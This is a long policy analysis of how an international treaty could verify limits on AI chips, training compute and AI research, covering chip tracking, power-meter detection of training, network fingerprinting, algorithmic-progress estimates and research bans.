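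The server has to verify that the right chip answered. Scher and Thiergart explain that each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key stored inside it. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. They think existing chips probably need better protection against tampering before rival governments could rely on this method. The chip also has to be connected to a network. If it stopped answering, the regime would have to find out whether it had broken, gone offline or left the country.

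The American industry has given mixed answers about whether such tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called a proposed law's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are.

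That proposed law, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, by Eastland, reports that by 3 December 2026 the relevant leaders in Congress had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, so the measure will probably become law, though it had not by that date.

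The Chip Security Act may be less demanding than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee approved in March made remote location checks one of several options. The Commerce Department could instead choose "periodic" audits, which chip owners could prepare for if they knew the date. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

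Even a strict version of the law would cover only chips outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is inside the country. The law could help develop the technology for a global registry, but China would be unlikely to accept a registry that left out most of the world's chips.

Location checks also do not reveal who is using a chip. A fund manager quoted in HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, a repost of an AFP report, says that Nvidia chips can sit legally in Malaysia while a customer in Shenzhen uses them remotely. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards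 blocking Chinese companies' access to clusters that could train advanced models.

### China's own chips

The chokepoint argument assumes that nobody can make useful AI chips without a few foreign companies. China is the strongest challenge to this assumption. The United States and its allies have denied Chinese manufacturers ASML's most advanced machines, but Huawei still designs AI chips and the Chinese company SMIC makes them.

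So far Huawei produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output of computing power. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC cannot match TSMC's most advanced processes, and Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory.

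Some of Huawei's production also depends on the chokepoints. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. If it had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Hindustan Times reports that CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, has started producing a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of this output is usable.

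Huawei has partly avoided the memory shortage by designing chips that use a more common kind of memory, which moves data more slowly. These chips will probably make up half of its 2026 production. They are meant for the early stage of inference, when a model processes the user's request, and are less suited to other work.

Horinger shows what Huawei can build with the chips it has. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the site had only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. That is a huge disadvantage in a race between companies, but Horinger could still break any of the proposed compute limits. At 40% of full speed, its 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than nine hours and 10²⁷ in about a year. Huawei's software probably gets less out of its chips than Nvidia's does, so the true times would be longer.

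Chinese chips can also handle at least some of the training. A research group that included Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to further train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight V4-Pro model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models*. At Horinger's ratio of power to chips, 1,000 of them would use about 1.5 MW, well below the size that satellites can reliably recognise. The group's work does not show that DeepSeek can do without Nvidia, because further training usually takes much less work than building such a model from the start. AFP also notes an earlier report by The Information that DeepSeek had developed a new model with thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips.

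The chokepoints therefore give the United States and its allies considerable power over every country except China. Using them could slow China down, but a global regime would also need inspectors at SMIC, CXMT and the factories that assemble Huawei's chips. If China admitted inspectors, their work would be easier because China depends on a few large manufacturers.

### Production outside the registry

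Tracking devices would make untracked chips more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid inspection. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has warned that export controls encourage competitive Chinese alternatives. He has an interest in selling to China, but the Chinese government has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to help its domestic industry. A state that distrusted foreign monitoring devices might similarly pay more for chips without them.

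Making such chips in secret would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert factory could not produce frontier AI chips today because the process is too complex and the buildings too large. Such factories also depend on foreign equipment. Under another measure attached to the defence bill, companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China.

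As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, a simpler chip factory could become good enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Someone who needed only 80 H100s would find it far easier to buy them on the black market than to build a factory.

A factory the regime already knew about might be a greater danger, if its owner underreported how many chips it made. A thousandth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Counting chips to within a thousandth would be hard because many parts are faulty. If a memory plant throws away four-fifths of what it makes, inspectors would have to check that the rejected parts do not work and are destroyed.

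## Checking what the chips are used for

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows data centres to run existing models. A data centre could do that for a year and then start training a forbidden model on the same chips. No chip would leave the building, so the registry would still look correct. An inspector who could read all the code and data would soon notice the change. But an inspector from a rival state could also copy the model's weights, read customers' data and perhaps learn about military work, so few owners would agree to such access.

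The regime therefore has to check how owners use their chips while learning almost nothing else. Baker and colleagues break the task into four questions: whether the owner did the work it declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether anyone has a hidden cluster. The first three concern chips that inspectors already know about. A cheat would exploit whichever of the four was checked worst, so checking the others well would offer little protection.

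Baker's group describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network that connects them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies, and interviews with staff. If one layer failed, a regime that used several could still rely on the others.

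The layers are meant to catch large violations, which involve thousands of chips running for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixteen times the limit of 10²⁴ in Scher and colleagues' draft. A regime that adopted that limit would need much more precise methods than one that banned only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Inspectors, cameras and staff

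Governments could begin by stationing inspectors in large data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates ways of enforcing AI rules through hardware, lists on-site inspection as "currently deployable". Inspection takes a lot of labour, though, and inspectors can't watch everything all the time. Cameras could cover some of the gaps. Data centres already have security cameras, but inspectors would need ones that show whether anyone has tampered with them, like those the IAEA uses. Inspectors could also visit during construction to check that a building has no hidden rooms.

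People and cameras can establish which machines are in a building and how they are connected, but not what they are calculating. Restricting the connections may help, because chips training a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas a chatbot's text takes up very little bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other and only a slow one to everything else. The group could still run existing models but couldn't efficiently take part in a larger training run. Inspectors would need to inspect the equipment but not the code, and minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

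How much this achieves depends on the limit. A group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months, but would need more than 600 years to reach 10²⁷.

Whistleblowers and staff interviews, which can also help to expose hidden clusters, work only if somebody involved in a violation talks or lies badly. That was reasonable to expect when OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, but it becomes less likely as AI takes over the work. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter which said, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. If that happens, a secret project might need only a few managers and technicians, whom a state could vet and watch.

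### Logs and licences inside the chip

A chip's own records would be the most direct evidence of what it has done. Many chips have secure boot, which allows them to start only with approved system software. That software could log the programs and data the chip used, and sign the log with a secret key so that inspectors could detect any changes. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. Inspectors could use it to test a developer's model without obtaining the model's weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined.

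Chips could also help to enforce the rules by slowing down unless they regularly received a digital licence. The regime would issue licences only to owners whose logs were in order, so smuggled chips would soon become useless. But the regime could also severely disrupt a member's legal computing by withholding licences, so Baker and colleagues mention proposals to require several parties to approve any decision to withhold them.

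All this requires the verifier to trust a chip someone else designed and manufactured, housed in a building the chip's owner controls. China would have to trust Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust Huawei. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025, that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

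The security record of such features is poor. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related features. A software update usually can't fix a hardware flaw, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues expect chips with new security features to take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total, though features already in leading chips could be useful sooner.

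### Taps on the network

Separate devices attached to the chips would avoid the worst of these problems. A monitoring device doesn't have to be as fast as an AI chip, so manufacturers could make it with older technology, perhaps in a factory that both governments supervised. Each government could take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions.

One such device, a network tap, records data that passes between chips or servers. No owner would want a rival to keep a copy, so the tap could instead store a fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the data. Any change to the data would in practice produce a different string, and nobody could reconstruct the data from the string.

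If inspectors later had questions, the owner would bring the original data to a secure site, where a computer would recalculate the fingerprint. A match would show that the owner had not altered the data. The computer could then check whether the declared work would have produced that data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for a gateway that would fingerprint and time-stamp all traffic entering and leaving a cluster.

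A tap at the edge of a cluster can't record what happens inside it. Taps between individual chips would be much more informative, but manufacturers would have to redesign equipment that is proprietary or shares a package with the chips. A tap is also of little use unless the owner leaves the traffic unencrypted or shares the key.

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install some off-chip devices in as little as several months of focused work. They are less confident about fingerprinting all network traffic, because nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be on a large scale.

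### Re-running a sample of the work

The secure site would also let inspectors test whether an owner had described its work honestly. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep records of their training runs, including copies of the model saved along the way, so that inspectors could repeat parts of the runs. In Baker and colleagues' version, inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of both training and inference to see whether they got roughly the same result.

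The sample can be fairly small. Suppose that 1% of the declared stretches are false and that re-running a false one always exposes it. Then 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance that all 300 miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Re-running a developer's calculations will not expose every false claim. The results may differ slightly from the originals, so inspectors have to accept near matches, and a dishonest developer may be able to fabricate results that pass. Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to detect such fakes.

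Baker's group would split control of the checking site between the verifier, who would supply and guard the computers, and the owner, who would control the surrounding building and everything that left it. The owner could restrict the output to a pass or fail, block radio signals and search the staff for storage devices. Each side would rely on its own people for the protection it cared about. Harack and colleagues want a similar neutral data centre, which the parties would build and secure together. Scher and Thiergart also want one, but call it "a tall order".

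Even a perfect check of the declared work would not show whether the chips had also done other work. Inspectors would have to compare the computing time the declared work needed with the total time available. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an unexplained 1% of that time would be enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

### Counting calculations with a power meter

Power meters could help with this accounting because every calculation uses energy. An inspector can clamp one onto a supply cable without touching the chips, and has to trust the meter but not the owner's hardware. The relationship is simple:

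energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The meter measures energy use, but inspectors want to know the number of operations. The energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic and the numbers involved, and cooling and idle equipment add a varying amount. The same reading can therefore come from a small or a large number of operations.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work this uncertainty allows. In the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some kinds of arithmetic run faster than the kind the owner declared. This is an upper bound, but they found that an operator could hide at least 41%. The upper bound fell to 5.9% if inspectors could re-run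 the declared work under known conditions and imposed the strictest restrictions the study considered.

That might be good enough for a high limit. If the same 5.9% applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden work would take more than five years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but could reach 10²⁴ in two days.

### Recognising training

Inspectors might not need to count operations if they could recognise training when it happened. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy by measuring the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*).

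A newer method doesn't need examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current an H200 chip drew while idle or running inference, and used a program to flag any current that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of continuous monitoring of permitted work.

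The method depends on the first recording being complete and accurate. When Kimpson left the idle periods out of it, the alarm was on for almost all of the chip's idle time, which inspectors would notice. A recording that someone had corrupted is more dangerous, because the program could then miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. The experiment also used only one chip and a tiny model with 168 million weights, while a regime that put a sensor on every chip would need millions of sensors.

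A meter on a whole building's power supply would be far cheaper. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used a simulation to test whether it could still detect training. Chips training a large model together all calculate at the same time, then exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. They draw roughly 30% less power during the exchange. Inference does not normally have such a regular rhythm, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

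The rhythm of training drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network can delay the whole run. A test searching for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the simulated runs when the rhythm was steady but only 59% when it drifted slightly. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their program divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then searches for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next.

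They set the program's threshold so that it would raise a false alarm on 1% of the five-minute records without a large training run. At that threshold, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even with the largest drift they tested. A modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With only one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Most disguised runs still set off an alarm within a day, and the most effective disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model.

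The researchers measured the extra compute by training a small language model, but the detection rates all come from synthetic data. The simulated training follows published measurements of data centres. For inference, the researchers had to devise their own model, which they have not compared with real power records. Companies do not share detailed measurements of whole facilities. If real inference is more rhythmic than the simulation assumes, honest owners will set off the alarm more than 1% of the time.

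Some honest owners will probably set off the alarm, because the program detects any regular cycle. Large batches of inference can produce one, and so can other software or a chip's own power management. Legal training runs would also set off the alarm, because the cycle does not show how large a run is.

### What to do about false alarms

A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run every five minutes (288 times a day), would flag one honest site about three times a day and 1,000 honest sites nearly 3,000 times. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine each day's readings into one test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms.

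Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, testing 1,000 honest sites every day would produce about one false alarm a day. A regime that covered every data centre above 10 MW could well have about 1,000 sites.

Suppose one of the sites is training a forbidden model and the meter detects it. The regime would get about two alarms that day, one true and one false, and couldn't tell from the alarms alone which was which. A government that accused both owners would be wrong about one of them, and any accusation it made on a day when nobody was cheating would also be wrong.

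(The test can run for longer than a day without a higher risk of a false alarm. But a long honest record would then delay the alarm if training began later, so the regime would have to restart the test regularly.)

Inspectors would therefore need a second check before accusing anyone. They could compare the site's network records with its declared work, or re-run a sample of that day's work in the neutral data centre. If the second check wrongly failed honest sites 1% of the time, and its errors were independent of the meter's, inspectors would make a false accusation about once every 100 days. That is still more than three a year, so a third check might be worthwhile before accusing a nuclear power.

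The same few sites might cause most of the false alarms, because their ordinary work runs in cycles. Inspectors could investigate each of these sites thoroughly once and keep a list of its harmless cycles, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. Inspectors would have fewer alarms to check, but they would need access to each site's hardware to make the list.

For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe steps. The regime would first ask the owner for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks, and only then ask for a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty.

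### What still has to be built

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, and included rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many small sites. Baker and colleagues also expect that determined states could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

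It is doubtful whether the five years of serious effort have begun. Engineers have started to build small pilots. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes Amodo's own system, which combines network taps with re-running on a single rack of H200s. A start-up called Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it and publish the results, including any failures. Even Amodo, a hardware company with an interest in the field's growth, describes this as early work.

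The field is also very small. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports on a workshop where about 40 people mostly agreed on what to build first: devices that fit into existing data centres, and a sealed cluster for checking what owners declare. Cankaya says the field is short of money and skilled people, and that mainland China has essentially no community working on treaty verification. That is a serious weakness, since Chinese experts would have to examine the same devices before their government could trust them. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its existing talks on AI with China to prepare verification measures.

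A September 2026 memo from The Future Society, an AI governance group, argues that countries outside the race between the United States and China can build the technology needed to enforce an agreement to slow AI development. In November, after thirty countries and the EU had endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, the group recommended that those governments start by agreeing on rules that inspectors can verify and building the means to check them. This order makes sense because some rules are much harder to check than others. A government that chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP before it had the means to check it might find that it could not enforce the limit.

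Harack and colleagues want experts to test confidential computing against extremely sophisticated attacks, engineers to build the network devices, and governments to plan a neutral data centre that could handle politically sensitive work. They also suggest studying data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine before an army moved them to a secret location. Baker and colleagues add tamper-proof server enclosures and small trusted clusters to the list, and propose that AI safety institutes, philanthropists and defence research agencies fund the research.

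Companies will develop some of this technology anyway, because their customers also want proof that a cloud provider is protecting their data. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that commercial tools will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control. Governments would have to pay for that extra security, and for a great many devices, since Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. One sensor for each rack would be cheaper than one for each chip, but it would leave more computing unaccounted for.

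If governments reached an agreement before the technology was ready, they would have to give inspectors more access to compensate. Scher and Thiergart think this could often work, since an inspector who can enter the building and read the code has less need for sophisticated sensors. Owners who refused to let anyone read their code could instead switch off the chips running it, because a meter can easily show that a rack is drawing no power.

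## Why the limits would have to tighten and research be watched

Algorithmic progress makes a limit on compute weaker each year even if everyone obeys it. A model that takes a banned training run today may take a legal one a few years from now. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that costs C today will cost

C / 3^t

after t years. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. What now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² after about 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is roughly 100. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored building, can perform 10²² FLOP in under three weeks.

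The regime could tighten its limits at the same rate, but the number of chips people could keep unmonitored would then fall from 16 to about five after one year and two after two years. By the third year, inspectors would have to account for single chips. Scher and colleagues conclude that without restrictions on research, any regime short of a draconian one would last only a few years, because ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors could still cut the power to any building they knew about, however low the limit fell. Enforcement would cost more, though, because many more people would be able to break the rules.

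### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from a study that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024, using hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard equation for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of text it learns from. E is the loss that no model could avoid, and the other symbols are constants. Ho's team assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D by a fixed percentage every year, and estimated that percentage from the data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, lists two similar estimates. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year, and a study of the falling price of using open models estimated it at threefold.

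Ho's data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability, it takes the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who debated the estimate with its author, agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress.

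Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and arrives at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It calls the evidence shoddy because many of the trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models, and developers may tune their models to the tests that researchers use to compare them.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Whose estimate | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP to become 10²² |
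|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end for Epoch AI and MIRI | 6.6 years | 16.6 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 10 | Best guess of Epoch AI | 2 years | 5 years |
| 20 | Forecast of MIRI | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 60 | Highest trend found by MIRI | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |

The last column matters because Scher and colleagues set their limit at a level they consider safe. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, 16 H100s would be enough to train it after about ten years of progress at the threefold rate, or five at the tenfold rate.

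The highest estimates are probably too pessimistic for this purpose. They measure how little compute a developer needs to match an existing model, and that developer can train on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities for about 3% of the training compute. If a halt succeeded, nobody would have built the dangerous model, so nobody could train on its answers.

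An average also hides sudden jumps. Ho's team estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at once. A regime could plan for a steady decline, but it might get no warning of a jump, especially if the discoverer kept it secret. Scher and colleagues also worry that an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

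### Whether small projects benefit as much

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, dispute that better methods reduce everyone's compute needs equally. They trained small language models, removed recent improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the tested improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than 100, whereas Ho's team had estimated a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

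Gundlach's team argues that most of the difference comes from two changes that save more compute as training runs get larger. One is the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, to the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other is a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct.

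This helps a monitoring regime, because someone with few chips would gain less from new methods than the table suggests. But according to Epoch AI, the largest experiment used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real models. A run of 10²² FLOP is 10,000 times larger than any they tried, and may be large enough to get much of the new methods' benefit.

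Volunteers have also made training much faster on a small task. In the NanoGPT speedrun, they compete to train a language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in 2026, a 33-fold improvement in 82 steps. That is five- or sixfold a year. Some of the gain may come from keeping the chips busier, which saves time without reducing the number of operations, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the other estimates.

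### The sharp fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

Compute limits wouldn't necessarily have to fall seven times faster as a result, because loss falls when a developer uses a larger model and more text as well as when it finds better methods. A cap on compute would restrict model size and the amount of text, but better methods would make the cap less effective. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The loss figures alone don't show how much of the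 improvement came from better methods.

The comparison may also exaggerate the change, because the earlier period was unusually slow. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it had not yet exploited. On this account, the steep decline reflects a company catching up and need not continue. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that this method may have produced the shape of the graph, though thezvi, who reports the suggestion, doubts it.

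Broader measures of capability have not broken their earlier trends in the same way either. On 5 December, METR hypothesised that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The sevenfold figure matters most for a limit based on loss, such as the one OpenAI has proposed. At the earlier rate, a developer whose model had a loss of 0.8 would have taken four and a half years to reach 0.7. At the 2026 rate, it would take less than eight months. A compute limit would have to allow for progress changing pace within a few months, possibly for reasons outsiders can't identify. A regime would therefore need a wide margin of safety and access to companies' records of both loss and compute.

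### Training across many small sites

The 16-chip limit depends on each small group of chips working alone. But 80 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so five groups of 16 could reach it together if separating them didn't reduce their performance. The draft would count them as one group and require monitoring, but an inspector who found only one of the five would see a legal number of chips.

Splitting training across data centres is much less efficient in practice, because ordinary internet connections are slow. Training methods that need less communication between chips would therefore help anyone trying to hide. They would also make it harder for inspectors to prevent training at known data centres by imposing slow network links. Scher and Thiergart expect that cheaters would spread the work out under an international ban, so the regime might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

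The danger is greatest where the compute limit is low. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would take 5,000 groups of 16, which would be very hard to organise in secret.

### Better models without more pretraining

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, as OpenAI did with its reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a general acceleration beginning in the months when developers started using more reinforcement learning and more compute for inference, and models started writing out their reasoning. One of its four measures, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, so the gains may not extend to every kind of task.

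The draft's cap on post-training limits how much a small group can improve a published model, but a discovery that made post-training more efficient would let the group improve it much more while staying under the cap. A training limit also doesn't restrict giving a finished model more computing time to work on each answer, because that involves no training.

To control inference, a regime would have to know what people were asking their models to do. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new model. Companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons, but it is unclear how many they miss. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring everything it does there. That can't work for a model whose weights anyone can already download.

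### When AI does the research

According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. A simple forecast by METR has AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

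Researchers disagree about how much AI has sped up progress so far. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi takes the estimate as a sign that AI could be improving itself without human help within a year, but notes that Anthropic redacted some of the evidence.

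nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to be of much help. Anthropic may simply have made the same change a year later. IFP adds that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

METR also let six AI models try to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. People had been spending roughly $2,500 for each 1%, so the models were still poor value. But they started from code that volunteers had been improving for almost two years, and newer models have appeared since. The result is also a problem for a monitoring regime, because someone could run small experiments like the speedrun on unmonitored chips.

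OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects a much larger effect. He thinks deep learning researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and that AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession "as soon as 2027". He points to mathematics, where an upgraded model began answering long-standing questions one after another.

A compute cap might slow this down. If the most valuable ideas work only at large scale, as Gundlach's team suggests, researchers would need large experiments to find them, which the regime would forbid. Epoch AI considers the argument suggestive but the evidence shaky. The cap would also offer less protection against a hidden project, which would be looking for ideas that work with few chips.

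### A ban on research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as compute, because progress in either can make up for a limit on the other. Their draft covers:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would bring it much closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the compute needed
- methods for training outside monitored buildings or getting round the compute limits
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
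- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would classify each of these activities as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and share what they learned with the regime. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

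To enforce the research restrictions, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the regime could track where those people lived and worked. It could also place auditors inside organisations whose work resembled banned research. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and employers could not hold them to confidentiality agreements. Inspectors reviewing medium-sized training runs would look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest banned research.

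Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Six developers listed 2,708 contributors to recent models, and Scher and colleagues use this count to estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. A much smaller group may be essential. David Luan, who ran an AI laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

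About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Keeping track of 5,000 specialists might be feasible, but if the next important idea could come from any of the 70,000, the regime would have to watch them all.

### Defining the ban and containing knowledge

General and applied research are hard to separate. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translation, which officials would probably have regarded as an application. Work on training data is also hard to classify. Epoch AI thinks much of recent progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. A hospital that assembled an excellent set of medical questions and answers would be doing medical research, but a developer could use the same set to improve a general-purpose model.

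The draft leaves these decisions to officials, who could revise the categories as the field changed. That is more practical than writing a permanent definition into law, but researchers might have to ask permission for a lot of ordinary work.

American nuclear law offers a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to make nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would face a stronger challenge because it would cover far more people and far more useful work.

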